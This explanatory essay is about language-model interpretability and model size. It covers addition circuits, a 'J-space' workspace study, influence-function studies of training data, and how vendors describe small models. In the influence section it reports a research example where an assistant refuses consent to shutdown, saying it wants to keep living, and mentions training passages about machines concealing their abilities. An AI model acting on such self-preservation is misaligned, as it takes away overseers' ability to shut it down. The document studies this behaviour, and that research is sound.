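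A slightly simplified rule shows why this works. Of the numbers with the correct last digit, the answer is the one closest to the rough estimate. These numbers are 10 apart, so the rule gives the right answer whenever the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimate of 92 is 3 away, so the rule gives 95. An estimate of 89 would have given 85, because 89 is closer to 85 than to 95. The rule needs no carrying, because the estimate already accounts for the tens.

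To get the last digit, Claude uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, much as people do. It also used this table when predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active. If we count 1959 as the year before the first volume, volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So Claude could use a small piece of learned arithmetic in a context that didn't look like a sum, which is some of what we'd expect from a person who understands addition.

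The researchers then asked Claude for the sum in one word, and after it answered 95, they asked it to explain briefly how it got that. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced how it produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features for rough size and last digit as before.

### Reading a model's self-description

A pupil could follow Claude's explanation to add 36 and 59 and get 95, but the explanation is wrong as an account of how Claude did the addition.

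Claude's explanation was probably wrong because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. People's written explanations mostly describe carrying, so a model that imitates them will describe carrying too. Nobody had written down the method Claude used, which combines a rough estimate with the last digit. Training produced that method because it gave the right numbers. Claude therefore needn't have been hiding anything, and there is no sign that it had access to the method it used and chose to describe another.

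When we ask a person how she reached an answer, we expect her explanation to depend on the method she used. Claude's explanation doesn't meet that expectation, since it described carrying after a calculation that involved none. Similarly, when a model explains why it recommended one job applicant over another, a plausible explanation isn't enough to show that the stated reason affected the recommendation. Changing the detail the model cited and seeing whether the recommendation changes would be more informative.

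People also invent accounts of their own mental processes, and Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point to well-documented cases in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In their view, human introspection is real but largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. An adult who adds 36 and 59 at a glance might also say that she carried the 1. The mismatch between Claude's explanation and its actual computation therefore doesn't show that Claude differs in kind from people, but it does mean that its fluent explanation deserves no more trust than a person's guess about how she recognised a face.

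Claude's "I don't know" also seems to depend in some cases on whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether it has the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for being unable to answer are active by default in Claude, and that features for familiar names suppress them. Claude therefore answers questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines to name the sport of Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Claude claimed that Batkin played chess. They also found that the same mechanism caused a mistake without this intervention, when Claude recognised a researcher's name and then made up a paper by that researcher.

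### A global workspace

The addition result is one example from a fairly small 2024 model, so it can't show that models' self-descriptions are always unfounded. A later study from the same group, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), suggests that some have a basis. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the internal states that a model can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

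The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processes that run in parallel without our awareness. We become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace, where the other processes can use it. The workspace can hold only a little information at once.

To find something similar in a model, the researchers developed a tool they call the Jacobian lens. Let h(ℓ, t) be the model's internal activity at layer ℓ and token t, which is a long list of numbers. The tool estimates how a small change in this activity affects the activity in the final layer, at the same token and at every later one. In symbols, it computes

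J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

over a thousand pieces of text. Multiplying the current activity by J(ℓ), and then applying the model's usual step for turning its final layer into token scores, gives a ranked list of words. These are the words that such activity tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging matters because it picks out what the model is generally ready to say and filters out effects peculiar to one text. The researchers call the part of the activity that a few of these word patterns can account for the J-space.

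The researchers tested five functional properties. The model should be able to report what is in the J-space, bring a concept into it on instruction, reason with its contents and use the same content for many tasks. Routine processing should mostly not depend on it. The tool identifies states that lead to words, so the J-space's link to reporting is partly built in. It is more surprising that the same states also had the other four properties.

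For example, the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appeared in the J-space, though neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, a swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

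They also repeated the rhyme test with the new tool. After a first line about a soldier marching into the night, Sonnet 4.5 ended the next line with "coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, it wrote "morning light", changing the word before the rhyme as well. The rhyme result therefore doesn't depend on one model or on the features of one replacement model.

In another experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So whether the model "knew" the passage was in Spanish depended on the task.

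The J-space also explains how a self-report can be better founded than the one about carrying in addition. In one test, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its internal activity and asked what it detected. When they added the pattern for "lightning" during the question, the model mentioned lightning only when it had to name the thought. It named the added concept in most trials, so its report depended on its internal state.

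Even in arithmetic, some steps appear in the J-space. When Opus 4.5, a larger model, computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the word list in that order. If it described the calculation as going from 21 to 42 to 49, it would be right about the order but might still be wrong about how it had added 4 and 17.

### What the workspace claim includes

The researchers also tested three structural criteria, which concern how the J-space is built into the model:

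- It should occupy a limited part of the model. In Sonnet 4.5, meaningful content appears about a third of the way through the layers and gives way to the next output token shortly before the end.
- Its capacity should be small. It typically holds about 25 word patterns at once and never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at a time.
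- Its contents should reach many other parts of the model. Later layers amplify J-space patterns up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and a small set of components copies them from token to token. Switching those components off reduced the rate at which the model reported a planted concept from 54% to 9%.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has the full architecture the theory attributes to the brain. They found no clearly separate specialised processes competing to enter the workspace. Signals in the brain also loop back to the areas they came from, whereas information in the model passes through the layers only once for each token. The researchers take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

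The researchers acknowledge that their tool can only name concepts that fit into a single token, and that some of its word lists make no sense to a human reader. The early layers may look empty because the tool can't read them. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will use the J-space.

Anthropic invited outside comments on the study. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the finding a landmark. They hold that being conscious of something means that it has entered the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less", so the finding matters more for machine consciousness on their view than on many others. The finding also favors their theory, which is a reason to give their objections more weight than their praise.

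Dehaene and Naccache's main objection concerned what they call ignition. In people, a faint image either enters awareness fully or fades away, with a sharp threshold between the two. The first draft of the study hadn't shown anything similar. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model artificial blends of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about the start of the workspace, the activity settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still don't consider ignition fully demonstrated. They also list differences in anatomy and sense of self, and note that the model has no body or lasting memories of events.

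Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude itself because Anthropic hasn't published Claude's parameters, but the researchers released code that works on other models. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the insides of language models, reproduced some of the findings on a model with public parameters. *J-Space*, an explainer on the AI website Hugging Face, does the same for a small example. It concludes that the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

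The study calls the same thing both "J-space" and "global workspace". The first name implies almost as little as McDermott's G0034, but the second brings in predictions from brain research. One is that holding a concept in mind while doing arithmetic should make the arithmetic worse, as it does in people. The model's arithmetic did get worse when tested this way, but only moderately.

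## What smaller and larger models learn from the same text

People who work with language models often say that smaller models understand less deeply. This may only mean that they make more mistakes. It could also mean, more specifically, that a smaller model learns mainly the wording of its training text, while a larger one also learns what the text is about. Two students who revise from the same notes can differ in this way, and an exam that repeats the notes word for word won't show the difference.

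Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, looked for such a difference in four Anthropic research models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. For each answer, they estimated which passages of training text had most increased its probability.

### Tracing an answer back to its training text

The researchers used influence functions, a statistical technique that estimates whether adding a passage to the training text would make the model's answer more likely. Testing this directly would mean retraining the model for each of millions of passages, which would take far too much computation.

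In the formula, θ stands for the model's parameters and z for a training passage. L(z, θ) is the penalty for the model's predictions on that passage, and f(θ) is the log probability of the answer, given the prompt. Then

influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. ∇L(z, θ), the gradient of the training passage, lists how fast the penalty on the passage changes as each parameter increases. Training on the passage moves the parameters against this gradient, hence the minus sign. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average penalty on all the training text curves as the parameters move. Where it curves sharply, a small movement would make many other predictions worse, so one extra passage can't move the parameters far. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for this. ∇f(θ), the gradient of the answer, then converts the movement into a change in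 the answer's log probability.

Suppose a model had only one parameter. If the gradient of the passage is −2, the curvature is 4 and the gradient of the answer is 3, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. This is positive, so more training on the passage would make the answer more likely. With a curvature of 40, the influence would be only 0.15.

For the largest model, H would have billions of rows and as many columns, so the researchers approximated it, mainly by treating each layer of the network separately. In tests on smaller networks, their estimates were about as accurate as those of the standard method and took far less time. They then scanned at least ten million passages of 512 tokens each.

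### An assistant that refused to be shut down

In the researchers' main example, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning and would like to continue for as long as possible.

For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of tokens with this exchange but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One described Anglican churches in colonial America, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another was about an Israeli government that had lost its majority and so had no right to "continue existing".

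For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, is lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. The next most influential was about a man dying of thirst in a desert who comes face to face with a snake. These passages share few words with the exchange, but in both, a character faces an end and wants to go on.

The contrast was similar for other answers. The table shows one influential passage for each model. The researchers sometimes chose an interesting passage from near the top of the list instead of the first one.

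| Answer | Passage for the 810-million model | Passage for the 52-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| A sum about how many clips Natalia sold | A lawsuit over the clips that held an elevator car | A worked puzzle about the average number of friends |
| Code for a binary search, with uninformative variable names | Text that repeats the letters A, B and C | A binary search in another programming language |
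| A ruthless plan to make paperclips | The word "paper", hundreds of times | An article on machines that might conceal their abilities |
| A joke biography of Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about the band Nickelback, which the joke mentions | A satire about Brexit on a Scottish island |

The researchers also translated the shutdown exchange, and a sentence about what water is made of, into Korean and Turkish. They took the ten English passages that had most influenced each English version and measured how much those passages influenced the translations. The influence was negligible for the smallest model and grew gradually with model size. An English passage can hardly make a Korean answer more likely unless the model has learned something from it besides the English words.

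The training passages behind the assistant's refusal suggest imitation, though the refusal sounds like evidence of a wish to survive. For the largest model, these passages were mostly stories in which an AI behaves like a living thing, often one that tries to preserve itself. Grosse and colleagues found no sentences in the training text nearly identical to the refusal, so they conclude that the model imitated such stories at an abstract level. They call this only weak evidence against real planning, because if a model had learned to plan from a vast number of examples, no single passage would stand out.

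### Where size made little difference

Simple facts and famous quotations showed no such contrast. When the answer was that people often measure inflation with the Consumer Price Index, influential passages for both the smallest and the largest model contained that fact. For Tolstoy's line about happy families, the hundred most influential passages all contained the line, regardless of model size. A model needs the right words to complete a quotation, and there seems to be no deeper way to do it.

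The largest model also used matching words. In one answer, an assistant says it wants to gather resources "in order to survive and thrive". When the researchers counted only influence through the top third of the model's layers, the most influential passage was a business text about organisations that "survive and thrive". When they counted only the middle third, it was an essay on why a machine with a goal might resist being switched off. So the larger model seems to use themes as well as matching words.

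Word order caused a more surprising failure. The researchers noticed that passages influencing "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they invented a fact that no model could have learned, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. A passage that ended with the name strongly influenced the matching completion, even when they reworded the rest. When they put the name first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence dropped sharply. Deleting everything about the presidency then made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

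Anyone who reads that sentence about Zorald Pfaff can say who the first President of Astrobia was, but by this measure the largest model wouldn't have learned to do so. Translation showed the same pattern. One text that alternated English sentences with their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116 on a new English-to-Mandarin translation. With the Mandarin first, its influence fell to 0.030, not much more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin alone. The effect appeared at every model size.

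The researchers suggest that this happens because a model's lower layers process the tokens it has read, and its upper layers work out the details of the next token. Training on a sentence that begins with Pfaff's name would then mostly change how the lower layers represent him, which does little to help the upper layers produce his name. The researchers add that full training might overcome the problem in ways their formula can't capture.

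### How much the influence estimates can show

The refusal came from an assistant built by further training a model larger than any of the four, not from either of the two models compared. The comparison therefore concerns what would make that same reply more likely in each model. The 810-million-parameter model might never have produced such a reply itself, in which case it may have relied only on a few familiar phrases. Its own answers could draw on its training text differently.

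All four were also pretrained models, which had only learned to predict text, so the results are evidence about how a model became able to give a reply, not about why a finished assistant gives that reply rather than another. The calculation covered only part of each network and left out attention. The researchers searched only a fraction of the training text and probably missed some passages with more influence than those they found. Their formula treats the effect of a passage as a small, smooth adjustment, so it would miss any learning that requires many parts of the network to change together.

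The lists of passages may make both models look less dependent on wording than they are. The researchers set aside passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such passages were real influences or errors in the method. The lists also cover only a small part of what shaped an answer. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the answer.

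The contrast between the smallest and largest models was among the most consistent patterns in the study, appearing in arithmetic, code, satire and translation. A fault in the method could produce this contrast only if it affected small models in particular.

### Word overlap and shared features

Before the influence study, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) tested how models behaved when matching words pointed to the wrong answer. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, they took BERT and RoBERTa, models of an older type that predict missing words from the text on both sides, and trained them further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

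"The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" contain the same words, but neither implies the other. A model that relies on word overlap will predict that one does imply the other. The researchers therefore compared accuracy on sentence pairs where relying on overlap gives the right answer with accuracy on pairs where it gives the wrong one.

After one pass through the training examples, the smaller version of RoBERTa got 99.4% of the helpful pairs right but only 9.7% of the misleading ones. The larger version got 99.8% and 81.4%. On an ordinary test of the same skill, their scores differed by only about two percentage points, too little to reveal that the smaller model was mostly matching words.

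More training also reduced the reliance on overlap. After six passes, the smaller BERT had a gap of 18.5 points between the two kinds of pair, while the larger BERT still had a gap of 63.5 points after one pass. But the smaller BERT scored only 62.0% and 43.5%, an average little better than guessing, so it relied less on overlap without having learned much to replace it.

Making models larger didn't reliably reduce their reliance on overlap either. In recognising paraphrases, some of the larger models relied on it slightly more than the smaller ones. Even the best model classified only 56.6% of the difficult pairs correctly.

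Bandel and colleagues think larger models do better because they learn more from rare examples. Fewer than one in a thousand training pairs contradicted the overlap rule, so a model had very few cases from which to learn not to rely on it. In a separate test using a standard measure of prediction error, the larger models were 4% to 8% better than the smaller ones at predicting likely sentences, but 15% to 33% better at predicting unlikely ones. If this explanation is right, a smaller model learns the common pattern but misses the exceptions, which would look a lot like shallow understanding.

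Models of that period could also learn some rules independently of particular words. In *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, An, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained T5 and GPT-2 to translate sentences into a formal notation, then gave them a second task with the same grammar but different vocabulary. Training on the first task raised T5's accuracy on the second from 18.7% to 71.9%, and GPT-2's from 8.0% to 47.9%. When the first task used a reversed grammar, it gave essentially no benefit.

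An and colleagues report that larger models did better at this. But their GPT-2 had about 345 million parameters, less than half as many as the smallest model in the influence study. So a small model can learn an abstract rule, at least when its training concentrates on that rule.

In 2025, Anthropic asked its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages and examined the model's internal features. The same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and led to a feature for largeness. The model then expressed that concept in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

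This agrees with the Korean and Turkish results, although the researchers used a very different method. Anthropic didn't name the smaller model in its summary, so readers can't tell whether the two models also differed in their training text. The proportion of shared features doesn't show how well either model answers in French or Chinese.

### What comes to mind for an abstract word

If larger models learn more about what words mean, they might organise concepts more as people do. Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, found some support for this in four older families of models. They compared how each model arranged words with how WikiData, a large public database of facts, relates the corresponding entries. They learned a mapping from one to the other, then tested it on words they hadn't used to learn it.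 For the best model, the mapping placed more than six words in ten close enough to the correct entry that it was among the 50 nearest of 4,000 candidates. Larger models in a family generally did better.

Christiansen and colleagues conclude that language models come to partly understand language. However, a model can closely match the relations recorded in WikiData, such as which city is in which country, without resembling people in other ways.

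Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested such a resemblance on 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. They repeated an experiment in which people had listed the properties or situations that came to mind for abstract nouns. Someone given "art" might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert, or of another abstract word such as "creativity". The models did this ten times for each of 293 nouns, listing four properties each time.

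Another language model sorted the properties into four categories, which were sensory and physical experience, emotion and inner states, social content, and verbal association. For each noun, the researchers calculated each category's share of the models' answers and its share of people's answers. They then calculated the correlation between the two shares across the nouns, separately for each category, and averaged the four correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two shares rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

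The best model reached about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 or so for two groups of people. Larger models didn't reliably do better. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and they resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

The people in the original study had seen German words and the models saw English translations, which could have lowered the agreement. But a second experiment with other words and categories gave a similar result, about 0.33 for the best models against 0.91 for people. For three of the models, human coders did the sorting instead of the sorting model, and the scores hardly changed. The finding about size is less secure, because companies don't publish parameter counts for many of their models and the researchers had to use estimates.

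Larger models did agree with people more than smaller ones when the researchers asked about the same kinds of meaning directly. The models rated how strongly 751 nouns related to dimensions such as emotion, colour and morality, and the best model reached a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can identify the emotional side of a word when asked, but don't bring it up as people do. Like the models that defined a rhyme scheme and then failed to use it, these models did better when told what to supply.

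The study is weaker evidence about understanding than the size of the gap suggests, because it measured resemblance to people, and a list of properties can be unusual without being wrong. A judge asked about "justice" might also name more legal terms and fewer feelings than most people would. The result is still evidence against the claim that larger models have a "deeper" understanding, if "deeper" means that they become steadily more human in how they treat concepts.

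### Shallower in what sense

The results support a fairly narrow use of "shallower", to mean that a smaller model's answers depend more on particular words. Researchers can test this by rewording a question, renaming the variables in a program or switching to Korean. The smaller model should then lose more accuracy than a larger one from the same family. If both lose the same amount, there is no reason to call the smaller one shallower in that task, even if it makes more mistakes overall.

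No fixed model size determines whether the word applies. BERT's larger version, which relied less on overlap, had about 340 million parameters, fewer than the model that the influence study treated as small. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the larger model in Anthropic's comparison, though it was fairly small for 2024. The word can also fit some of a model's answers better than others. The 810-million-parameter model drew on a lawsuit about elevator clips for a sum about Natalia's clips, but for a question about inflation it drew on a passage that explained inflation.

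## How smaller models behave in use and how practitioners describe it

Companies that sell language models usually offer several at different prices and advise customers on which to use. They mostly describe the smaller ones by their speed, cost and the kinds of task they suit, and tend to use mental words such as "understanding" and "judgment" for the larger ones. Tests of smaller models in use suggest that they have more trouble combining steps, but that training and prompting can matter as much as size.

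### What developers tell customers

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* recommends the model for "high-volume classification, simple data extraction" and other work where budget and speed are the main limits. OpenAI's August 2026 model list described GPT-5.6 Luna as "optimized for cost-sensitive workloads" and the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol as a model for "complex professional work". Anthropic's *Choosing the right model* suggests Claude Haiku 5.5 for customers who need the lowest price and the fastest replies.

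Anthropic advises starting with the larger Opus 5.5 for "tasks requiring nuanced understanding". Anthropic's *Claude models explained* credits larger models with "more wisdom, creativity, and writing skills", even when smaller models have similar benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* assigns "planning, coordination, and final judgment" to the larger model and narrower jobs, such as searching through code, to the mini model.

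A customer can use OpenAI's description to divide up the work, then test whether that division helps. "Wisdom" is harder to act on, because Anthropic says it may not show up in benchmark scores. But Anthropic also advises moving to the larger model if the customer's own tests show that the smaller one performs poorly.

Developers used to associate "thinking" with larger models too. In the 2025 version of *Choosing the right model*, Anthropic recommended Claude 3.5 Haiku for simple applications "with no need for extended thinking". Anthropic now suggests Haiku 5.5 for cheap deployments "needing strong reasoning". Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* lists four "thinking levels", from minimal to high, for one of the company's cheapest models. In such guides, "thinking" is a setting that adds time and expense and is available on both small and large models.

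These companies don't advertise a model as understanding less, presumably because they want to sell it. Anthropic comes closest to a general statement when it writes that its models differ mainly in "how hard a problem they can reliably carry". That is a claim about ability, and one way to test it is to join two easy problems into a harder one.

### Two easy problems in a row

In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) chained pairs of problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics questions, so that the answer to the first problem became a number in the second.

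In the first problem of one pair, the world has 27 unicorns left, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. So there are 9 Scottish unicorns, 6 of them female, and X = 6. In the second problem, Peter's locker is X cubic inches, a quarter of the size of Zack's, and Zack's is half the size of Timothy's. Zack's locker is therefore 24 cubic inches and Timothy's is 48.

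A model that sometimes gets single problems wrong will get more pairs wrong, even if it has no trouble combining them. The researchers allowed for this with the formula

gap = S(pair) − S₁ × S₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the model's scores on the first and second problems separately, and S(pair) is its score on the chained pairs. To take invented numbers, a model that solves 90% of the first problems and 80% of the second should solve 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the pairs. If it solves only 60%, the gap is −12 percentage points.

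Most models did worse than the formula predicted. In each of four model families, the gap between predicted and actual scores was 2 to 12 times as large for a cheaper model as for a more expensive one. On single problems, the cheaper models had scored about the same or slightly lower. GPT-4o mini, for example, nearly matched GPT-4o on single problems, so a customer who looked only at that score would not have known that its gap was larger.

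The figure of 12 is less dramatic than it sounds, because even a small gap is many times larger than one close to zero. Price is also only a rough guide to a model's size. A cleaner comparison is between the versions of Qwen2.5-Math with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, which scored nearly the same on single problems but very differently on pairs. The smaller version solved fewer than 60% of the pairs, though it solved more than 80% of a set of high-school competition problems, most of which were much harder than the pairs.

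The gap probably didn't arise because the models remembered answers to the original problems from their training text. When the researchers tested the second problems alone with the changed numbers, most models did about as well as on the originals.

The researchers found two other causes. Some models made mistakes on the first problem only because the second was in the prompt, for example by overlooking "each" or "per month". Others solved the first problem correctly and then got the second wrong. When the researchers put two unrelated problems in the same prompt, models solved the second almost as well as they did alone. So a longer prompt alone didn't cause the second kind of mistake, which appeared when the model had to use its earlier answer.

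The study doesn't show that a low parameter count causes the gap. When Hosseini and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model extra training on GSM8K problems, its scores on both single problems and pairs rose at first. With more training, its score on single problems kept rising but its score on pairs fell. They suspect that training small models on ever more text, much of it written by other models, may similarly improve benchmark scores more than general ability. If they are right, different training could narrow the gap without making the models larger.

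Later work also finds that models have trouble combining steps, though the effect of size is less clear. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) reports that such gaps "narrow with scale but persist" even in leading models. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) divided mathematics problems into intermediate steps and tested models on each step separately, then gave them the whole problem with either a plan or the plan and the answers to the steps.

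The most common failure for every model was to solve the steps separately but not the whole problem, even with this help. This happened on 33% to 48% of problems. In another kind of failure, the model couldn't do all the steps and still failed with the help. This happened on 6% to 9% of problems for gpt-oss-20b and the Qwen models, but on 16% for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama has more than three times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b, so across families, size was a poor guide to which model lacked the basic skills.

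### A confident style without the knowledge

A user who hasn't run tests like these may judge a model by how its answers sound. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed that such judgments can be badly wrong. They trained small models with public weights, including the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA, on ChatGPT's answers, many from conversations that users had posted online.

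About 70 paid raters, who didn't know which answers were ChatGPT's, judged roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 17% to 10% for the smaller one. ChatGPT scored 31% on the same questions.

The imitation model matched ChatGPT's style very closely. In GPT-4's ratings, the share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as for ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the imitation model also used a list 81% of the time, up from 13%. A second answer from ChatGPT itself did so 83% of the time.

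One question was how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, an older method of training a program by trial and error. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how good a situation is. The imitation model produced a tidy list of differences, much like ChatGPT's, but it wrongly described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has none. The researchers judged the whole answer inaccurate, but someone who didn't know the subject could easily have preferred it to a hesitant answer that was right.

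Tone is a better guide to what a person knows than to what a model knows. Someone who talks fluently about actor-critic methods has usually had to study them, so most of us have learned to treat such fluency as a sign of understanding. The imitation models had learned from examples to sound like experts, without the study that normally lies behind that fluency. Using GPT-4 as a judge didn't correct for this, because its ratings followed the same trends as the human ones.

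A small model can learn facts as well as style from a larger one, at least in a narrow area that the training examples cover. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the two LLaMA models on about 6,000 factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered, the models' scores on the factual test rose to 22% and 27%. Hosseini and colleagues mention training on larger models' output as one possible reason cheaper models had improved so much by 2024.

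### When a better prompt is enough

Some people who work with small models think that users give up on them too soon. Andrew Mayne, who writes about prompting, argues in *Small Models, Big Knowledge* that small models are "easier to misuse" rather than dumb. He gives the example of Babbage, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. When asked for airport codes, it might correctly give BOS for Boston but then give ORL for Orlando, whose international airport has the code MCO.

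Mayne thinks the model gets Orlando's airport code wrong because it has learned that codes are usually abbreviations of city names and applies this rule where it doesn't work. He suggests telling the model that codes sometimes don't match the city, giving a couple of examples and asking again. He reports that the model is then much more likely to answer MCO, the correct code. If so, it had learned the exception but didn't produce it by default, and a user who saw only the first answer might wrongly conclude that it didn't know the code.

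This is a good reason not to infer missing knowledge from one wrong answer. But Mayne gives no success rates, and his prompt is easiest to write if the user already suspects that Orlando is an exception. A user who doesn't suspect this could put the same warning in every prompt, but would then have to check that it didn't change correct answers such as BOS.

Poor prompting also doesn't explain the whole gap on chained problems, because Hosseini and colleagues included eight worked examples in each prompt to show the models what to do. But when they asked for a short Python program instead of an explanation in words, most models solved more of the problems, and the smaller ones gained the most. Part of what looks like a limit of the model may therefore depend on the form of the answer.

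Anthropic instead responds to the same uncertainty by recommending that customers start with a more capable model, because a smaller model's failures can be harder to tell from mistakes in the customer's setup. Anthropic earns more per token from the more capable model, but the advice also makes sense as a way to diagnose failures. If a stronger model fails with the same prompt, the prompt may well be the problem.

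### When the larger model does worse

Larger models can also rely more heavily on familiar associations between words. Communications of the ACM's *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better* describes an experiment by Michaelov and Bergen with sentences such as "few squirrels gather nuts" and "few squirrels gather nails". The second is more plausible, since most squirrels gather nuts. Models from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 generally had trouble with "few", and larger ones did worse. Michaelov thinks the larger models had learned a stronger link between squirrels and nuts, so "few" had less effect on their predictions.

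This conflicts with the influence-function study, which found that larger models depended less on wording. In other experiments from the period, performance fell as models grew and then recovered in still larger ones, so these results may not hold for current models. They do show that, on some tasks, a larger model is no less shallow than a smaller one.

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) compared 31 models on 1,485 benchmark problems. Models with at most 10 billion parameters did better than those with at least 70 billion on 115 problems (7.7%), while the larger models did better on 715 (48.1%).

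Hakim then told some of the models to keep their answers short on those 115 problems, for example to under 50 words in mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose by 26 percentage points, from about 40% to 67%, while the small models' fell by 3 points. Hakim concludes that the large models already had the ability and that long answers had introduced mistakes.

The selection of problems could explain some of this. With the ordinary prompt, the large models had mostly failed these problems and the small models had mostly solved them, so almost any new prompt had more room to help the large models. Testing a prompt change unrelated to length would show how much of the gain came from brevity. The large models moved ahead of the small ones in only two of the five subjects, which supplied 13 and 11 of the problems. Two of the four "large" models in this experiment were also below the 70-billion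 threshold.

Hakim calls this "overthinking". On these problems, the large models wrote longer answers than the small ones (an average of 202 tokens against 127), but with slightly fewer separate reasoning steps. "Long-winded" would describe those answers more accurately, and it suggests the remedy Hakim tried.

### Small models that overtake older ones

Developers keep improving the training of small models, so claims about what these models can do quickly go out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* (October 2025) reports that, at a third of the cost, the new small model coded about as well as Sonnet 4, which had been among the best models five months earlier.

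A small model can also come close to a larger one of the same generation. The Decoder's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.4 mini and nano, faster and more capable* gives scores of 54.4% for GPT-5.4 mini and 57.7% for GPT-5.4 on a coding test. But GPT-4o mini, which nearly matched its larger counterpart on single mathematics problems, did worse on pairs of problems. A close score on one benchmark is a reason to try the cheaper model, but the trial should include tasks with several steps.

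The difference also depends a lot on the task. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* reports these scores, which come from Anthropic's own tests in 2026:

| Model | Using a computer (OSWorld 2.1, offline subset) | Coding agents (Terminal-Bench 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 72.4% | 39.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 70.6% |

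Haiku 5.5 is much better than the previous Haiku at both computer use and coding. It is 11.5 points behind Sonnet 5.5 at computer use and more than 31 points behind on the coding test. Calling it "less intelligent" than Sonnet fits both results, but a customer who wants to automate form-filling needs to know that the gap in computer use is fairly small.

### Three descriptions of one mistake

Suppose someone planning a two-day event gives a small model a list of replies and asks it to count the guests, then work out the catering cost at £14 per guest per day. The model correctly counts 23 guests but gives the cost as £322, which covers only one day. The right answer is £644. The example is invented, but the error resembles those that Hosseini and colleagues found.

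People who work with small models might describe this in several ways, each of which suggests something different to do:

| Description | What it leads the user to expect | What it tells her to do |
|---|---|---|
| "It doesn't really understand." | Mistakes in anything to do with the event | Switch to a larger model or check everything |
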